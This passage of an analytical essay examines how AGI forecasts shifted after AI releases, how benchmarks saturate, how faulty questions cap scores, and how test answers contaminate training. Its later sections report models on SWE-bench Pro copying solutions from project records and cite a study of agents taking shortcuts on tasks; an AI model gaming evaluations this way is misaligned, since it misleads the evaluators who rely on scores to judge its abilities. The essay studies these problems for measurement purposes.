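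The medians alone are not enough to judge whether a nine-year shift was too large, because that depends on the probability the crowd had already given to earlier dates. Suppose that in October 2022 the crowd gave a 30% chance that a system would pass the harder tests by October 2031. Raising this to 50%, which makes October 2031 the median, requires a likelihood ratio of 2.3, meaning that the new evidence is 2.3 times as likely if a system will pass by then as if none will. Starting from 20% would require a ratio of 4. A ratio of 2.3 for ChatGPT and GPT-4 together seems defensible, but 4 is harder to justify, since many people who expected AGI to take decades also expected chatbots to get better.

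The drop in April 2022 coincided with a paper on PaLM, a Google language model trained with much more computing power than GPT-3. In May the AI company DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Neither attracted the public attention that ChatGPT later did. A Metaculus user whom Alexander quotes argued that PaLM confirmed a predicted pattern, in which models improve steadily as developers add computing power. The user added that even a predictable result removes uncertainty. This reasoning is sound, but it justifies only a modest change for a forecaster who already thought the pattern was likely to hold. Another user, whom Alexander cites as a critic of the sudden change, said that the community had been "wildly out of line with progress" beforehand and arguably still was.

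Some of the drop may have come from new users. Commenters under Leong noted that the number of people forecasting on the easier question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and asked whether existing users had changed their minds or newcomers with earlier dates had joined. The medians alone can't show which happened. Alexander thinks users overreacted to GPT-3, cutting about 20 years from the forecast and then adding 15 back for almost no reason. He may be right, but The Decoder reports only about 20 forecasters at the beginning, and a few newcomers to a group that small can move the median by years.

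A release may also prompt people to rethink a forecast without being the reason they change it. Alexander quotes Kokotajlo as saying he shortened his timeline partly because he sat down and built models for the first time in two years. Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, had estimated that AI would be able to do everything people do by 2052, based on the computing power needed to match a human brain. In 2022 she moved this date to 2040. By Alexander's count, only one and a half of her four reasons for the change were that language models had impressed her more than she expected. The others were a lower bar for what counted and corrections to her forecasting model, such as the cost of computing.

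One reader of Leong's 2023 post extrapolated the forecasts with straight lines. The forecast date for the harder question had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year, and on that line it would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line through only the forecasts since the start of 2022 fell by 16 years per year, which brought the match forward to 31 October 2023. Another reader objected that the choice of line can decide the answer in advance. The trend did not last, and in October 2026 the median was only about a year earlier than in spring 2023.

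### Why the easier question's date moved later

Between December 2024 and October 2026 the median for "weakly general AI" moved almost 11 months later, although AI models improved greatly in that time. The question's wording explains part of this. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early copy of the easier question, requires one system to do four things:

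- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award from a chatbot contest that has since ended;
- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

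The limit of ten exams probably rules out most leading models whatever their score, because they learned from huge amounts of web text that must contain many old SAT papers. A company that sells chatbots also has little reason to work on a video game from 1984. The question closes only when someone demonstrates a system that meets every condition or its developers credibly state that it can. In 2022, one forecaster in Alexander was already more worried about whether anyone would run all the tests or make such a statement than about whether AI could pass within a decade.

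But these rules were in place before most of the forecasts in the table, so they explain a change of date only if forecasters learned something about them, such as that no developer was trying. The date can also move for a simpler reason, because when a possible arrival date passes without AGI, the forecaster has to spread its probability over the later dates.

In December 2024 the crowd gave a 25% chance by 1 September 2025, 50% by 14 October 2026 and 75% by 8 May 2029. By the end of August 2025, the first 25% could be ruled out. A forecaster who had learned nothing else would have moved the median to the old 62.5% point, halfway through the remaining 75%. If the probability tapered off steadily after October 2026, that point was around November 2027. The actual median on 31 August 2025 was 19 April 2027, so it had moved later by less than the passage of time alone would justify. The forecasters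 may well have seen the models of 2025 as evidence for an earlier date.

We can say less about the following year. Starting from August 2025, the same calculation gives an October 2026 median in 2029, two years later than the actual median. But the actual median probably includes old predictions that users never updated, which would make it too early.

### Surveys of researchers and superforecasters

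AI researchers' forecasts changed less smoothly than the technology did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in summer 2022 and 2047 in October 2023. The date moved by one year over the six years in which GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM came out, then by 13 years over the 15 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers probably reacted either too little before 2022 or too much afterwards.

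The median forecast for automating all occupations moved later, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, before moving earlier to 2116 in 2023. Each survey had mostly different respondents, and the 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, though authors from the original and added venues had similar opinions. Even within the 2023 survey, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 34-year wait for machines that beat people at every task, compared with 17 years for those who gave years for fixed probabilities. That gap is larger than the 13-year revision to the forecast for such machines.

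*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late-2019 survey that re-asked the question to some of the researchers who had answered it in 2016. Their combined forecast for AGI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance. The 2019 survey also found that forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier. If the later date for AGI was a real change, researchers had pushed it back even while expecting particular abilities sooner.

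The 2023 survey contains a possible sign of overreaction. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for particular tasks hardly changed. Of the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, such as folding laundry and winning a mathematics competition, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date moved only 1.0 year earlier. One possible explanation is that the particular tasks were already much closer. A task that researchers placed six years away in mid-2022, and moved one year earlier in October 2023, would then have been less than four years away. That wait is about 37% shorter, compared with 35% for the forecast for every task, which went from 37 years to 24. But most of the 37% comes from time passing, so the comparison doesn't settle whether researchers overreacted.

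Superforecasters started with much later dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made and debated forecasts for four months. One question was when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test and succeed at expert questions, programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. These criteria fall between Metaculus's two lists in difficulty, so a forecaster who agreed with Metaculus would have answered somewhere between 2028 and 2040.

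The superforecasters' longer timelines were not very stable, either. In a follow-up survey they gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Only about 26% of them thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among the experts the shares were 36% and 61%, and the two extra years cannot explain gaps this large.

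### Where forecasters reacted too little

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to judge than forecasts of AGI dates, because the results are known within a few years. In mid-2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores for June 2022. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected 57% on MMLU, up from 44%, and the result was 68%. On MATH, a set of competition problems for strong school students, the best score was about 7% when the benchmark came out. The superforecasters expected 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%.

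Steinhardt himself had expected even lower scores on MATH. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023, and the results fell near the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. One large surprise seems to have been enough for him to correct his estimate of how fast scores would rise.

Other forecasters adjusted less well. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 XPT questions resolved by mid-2025. Participants had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts), and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. The superforecasters did worse on AI in particular, since the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

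The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey in which a panel predicted the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but no more than one each. The experts were too cautious, but with so few problems we cannot tell by how much.

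The surveys of researchers provide similar evidence about everyday abilities. When Alexander graded the 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. Only one, beating the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside the range the experts had considered 90% likely. A mostly new group forecast the same milestones in the 2022 survey, and ChatGPT met five of them within about three months. These experts had expected AI to take ten years to give good answers to questions with no agreed answer, nine to explain an AI's moves in a computer game, and four or five to meet each of the other three milestones.

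The survey asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it in less than a year if it chose to. OpenAI had ChatGPT ready within three months, so these tasks were already feasible when the experts answered. The experts also gave future dates for some things AI had already done. They expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019.

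The experts' forecasts were off, but it is easy to exaggerate by how much. Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 experts predicted and none that came late, but none could have come late, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. A better check is to compare the number of early arrivals with the number a good forecaster would have expected. If the experts had given each of the nearly 30 remaining milestones a 5% chance of being met within three months, they would have expected one or two. Five were met, but a single system met them all, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

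Alexander suspects that respondents name a waiting time that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. They may say "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless. Between those years, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept the same waiting time, and not at all if they had kept the same date. Keeping the same waiting time can be rational. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each coming year will always put the median 13 or 14 years away. But this makes sense only if the forecaster learns nothing about the odds over time, and AI researchers had learned a good deal by 2022.

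None of these errors directly shows that forecast dates for AGI were too late. A forecaster can underestimate MMLU scores and still be right that high MMLU scores are weak evidence about AGI. But forecasters who justified a late date by predicting slow progress on benchmarks lost that justification when scores rose faster than they expected.

### Weak signals and strong ones

Metaculus dates for AGI swung by decades, while forecasts of benchmark scores stayed too low for years. Both may reflect a general tendency to make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. People did this in the experiments reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021).

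In the simplest version, 500 participants judged which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Each saw a signal that pointed to the right answer with a known probability p, where 0.5 would be useless and 1 would be proof. Participants became too confident after signals with p below 0.6 and not confident enough after signals with p of two-thirds or more. They reacted to very weak signals as if the signals were twice as strong.

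The researchers fitted a formula to these responses. If S is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people behave as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. The formula matches the correct value at p = 0.64, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so people overreact to weaker evidence and underreact to stronger evidence. Someone who follows it will treat Ana's ratio of 1.5 as 1.56 and end at 28% instead of 27%. If the true ratio were 9, they would treat it as about 5 and end at 55% instead of 69%. This pattern therefore can't explain the gap between Ana's forecast and Ben's. A forecaster who reaches 69% when the true ratio is 1.5 must have misjudged how common good chatbots would be if AGI were far off.

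The participants knew how reliable their signals were, which nobody knows about an AI release. But Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in a sports-betting market and in the prices of stock-index options, where real money was at stake. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and daily news was weak evidence, and too little when the outcome was close. Participants in the experiments also gave too little weight to the number of signals they received. A forecaster with both habits would overreact to a single release and still underestimate the trend across many releases.

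### A test for moving too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test of whether someone changes their mind too often. The test needs only the person's sequence of probabilities, so it can be applied without knowing what each piece of evidence was worth. It relies on the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain as they do so.

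The test measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the probability goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of the next change, so p − q is zero on average, and so is the whole expression.

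Before Ana knew whether the chatbot would appear, for example, her forecast had a 66% chance of rising from 20% to 27% and a 34% chance of falling to 6%. Her expected movement was about 0.010, and her uncertainty would fall by the same amount on average, from 0.160 to 0.150.

Suppose someone's probability of AGI by a fixed year rises from 0.20 to 0.50 after one release, falls to 0.25 during a quiet period and rises to 0.60 after the next release. The movement is 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.35², or 0.275, and uncertainty has risen by 0.08, from 0.16 to 0.24. A rational forecaster who moved that much would normally have become more certain.

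This path is only weak evidence of overreaction, because the equality holds only on average. A rational forecaster can see strong evidence one way, then equally strong evidence the other way, and return to their original forecast. For a rational forecaster who starts at 0.20, the expected total movement until the question is settled is 0.16, and a general bound allows movement of 0.275 or more up to 58% of the time. Using a tighter bound from Augenblick and Rabin, we could reject rational updating with 95% confidence only if movement exceeded about 2.2, eight times the movement in this path. For their main test, which pools many forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, or about eleven paths like this one.

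We also cannot use the test to judge whether Metaculus users overreacted when their median fell from 2055 to 2033. A change in probability from 0.2 to 0.5 is large for any forecaster because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but dates have no such fixed scale. A forecaster might give a 49% chance of AGI by 2033, almost no chance between then and 2055, and 51% from 2055 onwards, with a few points of that in 2055 itself. The median is then 2055. If the chance by 2033 rises by just two percentage points, to 51%, the median falls by 22 years. Real forecasts are smoother, but modest evidence can still move the median of a widely spread forecast by many years.

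Augenblick and Rabin prove a similar result for expected values, such as an average predicted date. Unless we know how widely the possible outcomes are spread, we cannot call any sequence of these forecasts too volatile, because some rational forecaster could produce it with a probability as close to 1 as we like. The test also assumes that the same person made all the forecasts, which is a problem when the crowd of forecasters changes.

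The researchers also applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their growing certainty justified, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. For the reasons above, this excess can't be compared with the swings in the Metaculus medians, which look larger.

A fair test of AGI forecasters would need each person's probabilities for fixed events, such as a system passing the harder Metaculus tests by 2035. Researchers could run it without waiting for AGI, because the equality holds over any period. They would need many different events, though, because thousands of people reacting to the same release on the same question are not thousands of independent observations. A forecaster could also pass and still be wrong about AGI, because someone with a mistaken idea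 of what chatbots imply, perhaps like Ben, can update consistently with that idea.

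## How benchmarks saturate and what a near-perfect score hides

Benchmark scores don't rise at a steady pace, which may partly explain why superforecasters so badly underestimated the 2022 results on MATH. A percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, so even if ability grows at a constant rate, the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it reaches this last stage, where the best models all have nearly the same score and the benchmark no longer shows which is better.

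### Why steady progress gives an S-shaped score

Test designers often describe the link between ability and score with a logistic curve. If a model has ability θ and the questions have difficulty d, the model's expected share of correct answers is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7.

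Suppose the questions have difficulty 3, and the best model's ability starts at 0 and rises by exactly one unit a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain in points | | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

Ability grew by the same amount every year, so the sudden rise in scores and the later plateau come from the test. Judging by the scores, an observer would report in year 3 that progress had become three times as fast, and might report in year 6 that it had stalled.

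The test shows even less outside these years. The score would have risen from 0.2% to 5% in the three years before year 0, and it would rise from 95% to 99.8% in the three years after year 6. On a 40-question test, that last rise means going from about two mistakes to usually none. This could matter a lot in practice, because small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks.

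Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which changes the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off. A test whose questions are all equally hard is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level and nowhere else. A test with a wide spread of difficulty covers a larger range, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

An S-shaped score curve doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily, either. A real slowdown that began in year 5 would look much like the plateau in the table, and we would need a harder test to distinguish it from steady growth.

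### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it cannot statistically separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest it allows. To put a number on this, they take the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and compare the gap with the noise expected from a limited number of questions:

noise = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

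R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here m is the effective number of questions. An index near 1 means the gap can't be distinguished from noise, and an index near 0 means it clearly can. The researchers call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

By default, m is the square root of the actual number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the top-ranked model scores 95% and the fifth-ranked 92%. Under the default, the 400 questions count as 20, the noise is 7.8 percentage points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which is high saturation. If all 400 questions count, the noise falls to 1.7 points, R rises to 1.72 and the index falls to 0.05.

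Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root as a practical compromise, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look almost impossible to saturate. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little (a correlation of 0.92). A low index does not guarantee that a benchmark separates the best models. The usual 95% standard requires a gap of at least 1.96 times the noise, so even the version with an index of 0.05 fails to separate the first model from the fifth.

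With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. Most of the 60 were popular tests that had appeared in at least five reports from AI developers, so the share among all benchmarks may differ.

When the researchers analysed many properties together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The effect of age is modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the raw trend was not statistically significant. The effect of size arises partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. If the benchmark above had 10,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.86 to 0.48.

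Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, and neither did keeping the questions private. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Even if private tests saturated at a rate of 25% and public ones at 50%, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of the four private tests were saturated, which would make the two groups look alike.

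The index also depends more on how close the best models' scores are to each other than on how close they are to a ceiling. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best models almost automatically count as close to it. LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and expect that better models could spread the scores out again. The same gap between scores can even give a lower index near 100%, where scores are less noisy. With 400 questions, the index is 0.96 for scores of 50% and 47%, but 0.86 for scores of 95% and 92%. Anyone using the index therefore needs to see the scores too.

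### How faulty questions lower the ceiling

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a perfect model will be marked wrong on them and score 90%. A model that scores 88% can then gain only 2 more points by answering more questions correctly, though it appears to have room to gain 12.

More generally, let f be the share of faulty questions, p the model's success rate on the sound ones and g its chance of getting credit for a faulty one. The score is then (1 − f) × p + f × g, so the ceiling is 1 − f only if g is zero.

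SWE-bench Pro takes programming tasks from the history of real software projects, has a model write the missing code and runs tests on the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for the flawed SWE-bench Verified. It then audited SWE-bench Pro in two ways, using AI agents supervised by a researcher and, separately, five experienced engineers for each suspicious task. The ag-based review found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and the engineers found 34.1% broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

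Some tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, and others had instructions that were incomplete or misleading. These faults make good solutions fail. A fourth fault, tests that check too little, lets incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task scores 70% from those alone. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, so the last few points on such a test may reflect something other than programming skill. Weak tests probably explain some of the passes on broken tasks. A model might also have guessed what the original programmers did, or already seen it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the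 testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

The share of broken tasks is uncertain. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%, a range that includes the record of 80.3%.

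FrontierMath had similar flaws, even though expert mathematicians had written and checked its questions. It is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed another 12.

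Before the update, these errors may have looked like a limit on AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, reports that GPT-5, given 32 attempts at each problem in the three easier tiers, solved 29% on an average attempt and 46% at least once. Each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before. All models together had solved 57% at least once.

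Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, leaving 57% unchanged. The match may be a coincidence, since some errors were probably minor enough for a model to get credit anyway, and some sound problems were surely too hard. But errors probably made some of the problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 impossible for anyone to get right as they were marked.

### How long FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted

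Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems, which are at the level of mathematical research. Problems at the upper end of the benchmark can take a specialist several days. Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score in July 2025, at 6.3%. Most leading models scored 0%, so the test could not rank those models against each other.

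The next two records come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The scores for the corrected set come from the software company Vellum, which reproduces those OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The numbers of problems are calculated from the percentages and the size of the private set.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Problems solved |
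|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corrected | 73.2% | 30 of 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 87.8% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

Scores on research-level mathematics rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in 14 months. But corrections to the problems account for some of the jump from 38% to the later scores. Epoch AI changed or removed 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. If models could not earn credit for any of those 19 before the corrections, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of about 30 sound problems, or 60%. That figure is an upper limit, and the true one is probably lower, because models did get credit for some problems that later needed repair.

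Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one such repair from January 2026. The program that marked the answers had a fault, and after fixing it Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. On a test this small, one problem is about two percentage points. Astra's lead of almost ten points over Fable 5.1 is only four problems, too few to be sure that Astra is better at this kind of mathematics.

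OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If that access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, the model should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept back. It solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions published in 2025, had not reached this stage in Akhtar and colleagues' data. The fifth-best model was 11.4 points behind the best, and the saturation index was 0.22. When the noise is calculated over all 2,500 questions, the gap is nearly nine times as large. However, the study collected benchmarks from reports published up to November 2025, and Tier 4's history shows how much can change in the following ten months.

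### What happens when harder tests replace solved ones

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) describe how benchmark scores saturate, partly because models improve and partly because test questions end up in training data. Researchers respond with new benchmarks, and the cycle repeats. The new benchmarks are necessary, but they can distort our view of progress.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces one replacement for saturated benchmarks. Bloom selected 68 of the Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

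The same model thus scored about 98% on one set of hard mathematics problems and 3% on another. Someone arguing that AI has mastered mathematics can cite the first score, and a sceptic can cite the second. Neither score measures how far Astra is from a human mathematician. Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems when the test began, so the human score was 0%. FrontierMath Tier 4 also requires only a final answer that a program can check, while the Erdős test requires a complete proof.

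New benchmarks nearly always start with low scores because their makers choose questions that current models fail. If the scores then rise quickly, a chart of them will show one steep line after another, even if ability is growing at the same steady rate as in the table of scores above. If people look mainly at the newest test, AI will always seem to be failing.

Keeping only the questions that models fail can also raise the share of faulty ones. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong for 50 of them, and current models correctly answer 90% of the rest. If the team keeps only the questions on which the models are marked wrong, it keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 34%. I don't know of evidence that this caused the errors in FrontierMath or SWE-bench Pro, but the possibility is a reason to check the questions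 that no model can answer.

### Joining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to follow progress across tests that saturate at different times. Epoch AI's *Overview* says it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is the logistic curve with one addition:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A statistical program finds the values of all three that best fit the available scores.

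Overlapping results let us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the first and model B scores 73%, so B is one unit more capable than A. On the second, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, so C is one unit more capable than B, and therefore two units more capable than A.

Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. A model needs about 13 more points on this scale to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but about 35 to do so on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. A steep benchmark saturates sooner at the same rate of progress, so a fast rise on one test need not mean that AI is improving unusually fast at what the test measures.

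To qualify for the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where tests are most informative. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives September 2026 scores of 166 points for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences are much smaller than the gap between 3% and 98% might suggest. The single number also hides differences between fields, since Astra leads in mathematics but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering.

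The index has the same faults as the benchmarks it uses. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular tests, which makes their models seem more capable than they are. The formula also assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100%. If faulty questions keep every model from scoring above 70% on a benchmark and nobody has noticed, the formula will count the missing 30% as a lack of ability.

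It is harder to tell whether equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress. According to Epoch AI, a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the sizes of the steps come from the choice of a logistic curve. Other curves could fit the scores just as well and give different step sizes. The data support the order of the models much better than the distances between them.

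The essay applies this to the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers had begun training models for. The index may therefore have shifted towards what the new models did best. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which fits this explanation, though the essay calls the evidence far from conclusive. A real acceleration would also have encouraged researchers to write harder reasoning tests.

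### When saturation means mastery

If every leading model scores 100% on a sound test of adding three-digit numbers, the models can add three-digit numbers. The test no longer distinguishes between them because they have all mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and call saturation neutral. It becomes a problem only when high scores do not reflect mastery.

A saturated benchmark is less useful for judging which model is best, but a high score on it is still evidence of ability because the model had to answer the questions. Astra's 40 correct answers out of 41 are good evidence that it can solve difficult, well-defined mathematics problems, especially as Epoch AI had corrected the problem set beforehand.

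How much a near-perfect score shows depends on what the test covers. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham says benchmarks have usually combined text-only questions, answers that are easy to grade and tasks that experts can do within hours. He considers this combination obsolete but expects plenty of room for progress on tests that drop one of these limits. His team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI models the manual and asked in which step each part was first used. The best models scored about 40%. The team had no proper human baseline, but its informal trials suggested people could do the task in well under half an hour.

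## How test answers and test practice get into training

Benchmark items should be new to the model, but language models learn from web text, and many benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. Contamination means that test items, their answers or close variants appear in the material a model trains on or can look up. It raises a score without making the model better at new problems.

### What memorised answers add to a score

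Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems of some kind, and it has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of a benchmark's items. It gets the memorised fifth right and solves 60% of the rest, so its score is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

A rival that can solve 65% and has memorised nothing scores 65%. The benchmark therefore puts the weaker model first, by 68% to 65%.

More generally, if p is the share of problems a model can solve and m is the share it has memorised,

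score = m + (1 − m) × p

so memorisation adds m × (1 − p). If a model has memorised a fifth of the items, it gains 14 points when it can solve 30% of such problems, but only one point when it can solve 95%. Contamination helps weak models most, and on an easy test it is hard to detect in strong ones.

These figures assume that the memorised items are a random sample. The model in the first example would still score 60% if it had memorised only items it could solve anyway, but 80% if it had memorised only items it could not solve.

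Contamination can also hide progress. Suppose one year's model can solve 60% of a test's problems without having seen them, and the next year's can solve 80%. If both have memorised the answers to a fifth of the problems, they score 68% and 84%, so the gain looks like 16 points instead of 20. If only the newer model has memorised them, the scores are 60% and 84%, and the gain looks like 24 points. Contamination makes progress look faster than it is only when newer models have memorised sufficiently more of the test than older ones.

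### How answers and practice reach a model

| Route | What the model gets | What happens to the score | How testers could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim leakage | Test items and answers, word for word, in its training text | It rises on the leaked items | Search the training text, or ask the model to recite an item |
| Paraphrase or translation | The same problems in other words or another language | It rises on those items if the model recognises them | Compare meanings as well as words, or write new items |
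| Training on the test task | Practice on similar questions | It rises on all items of that type, including new ones | Give every model the same practice, or change the format |
| Lookup during the test | Answers from a web page or a file | It rises on items whose answers the model can find | Read the log of searches and commands, or repeat the test offline |
| Selective publication | Nothing | The published score is higher than a typical one | Record every attempt, or have someone else repeat the test |

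*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reviews earlier research on several of these routes. Paraphrased test items get past filters that look for identical text. Test material can also enter training indirectly, through datasets others built from the benchmark. Even a secret test can leak through its scores, because a developer can repeatedly submit new versions of a model and keep the changes that raise its score.

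A model can look up a test answer that it never saw in training. If a programming task comes from a public project's history, the model may find the solution in the project's records, as some models did on SWE-bench Pro. Looking things up is a normal part of office work, but a model that copies an old fix has not shown that it can fix a new bug.

### Searching the training text

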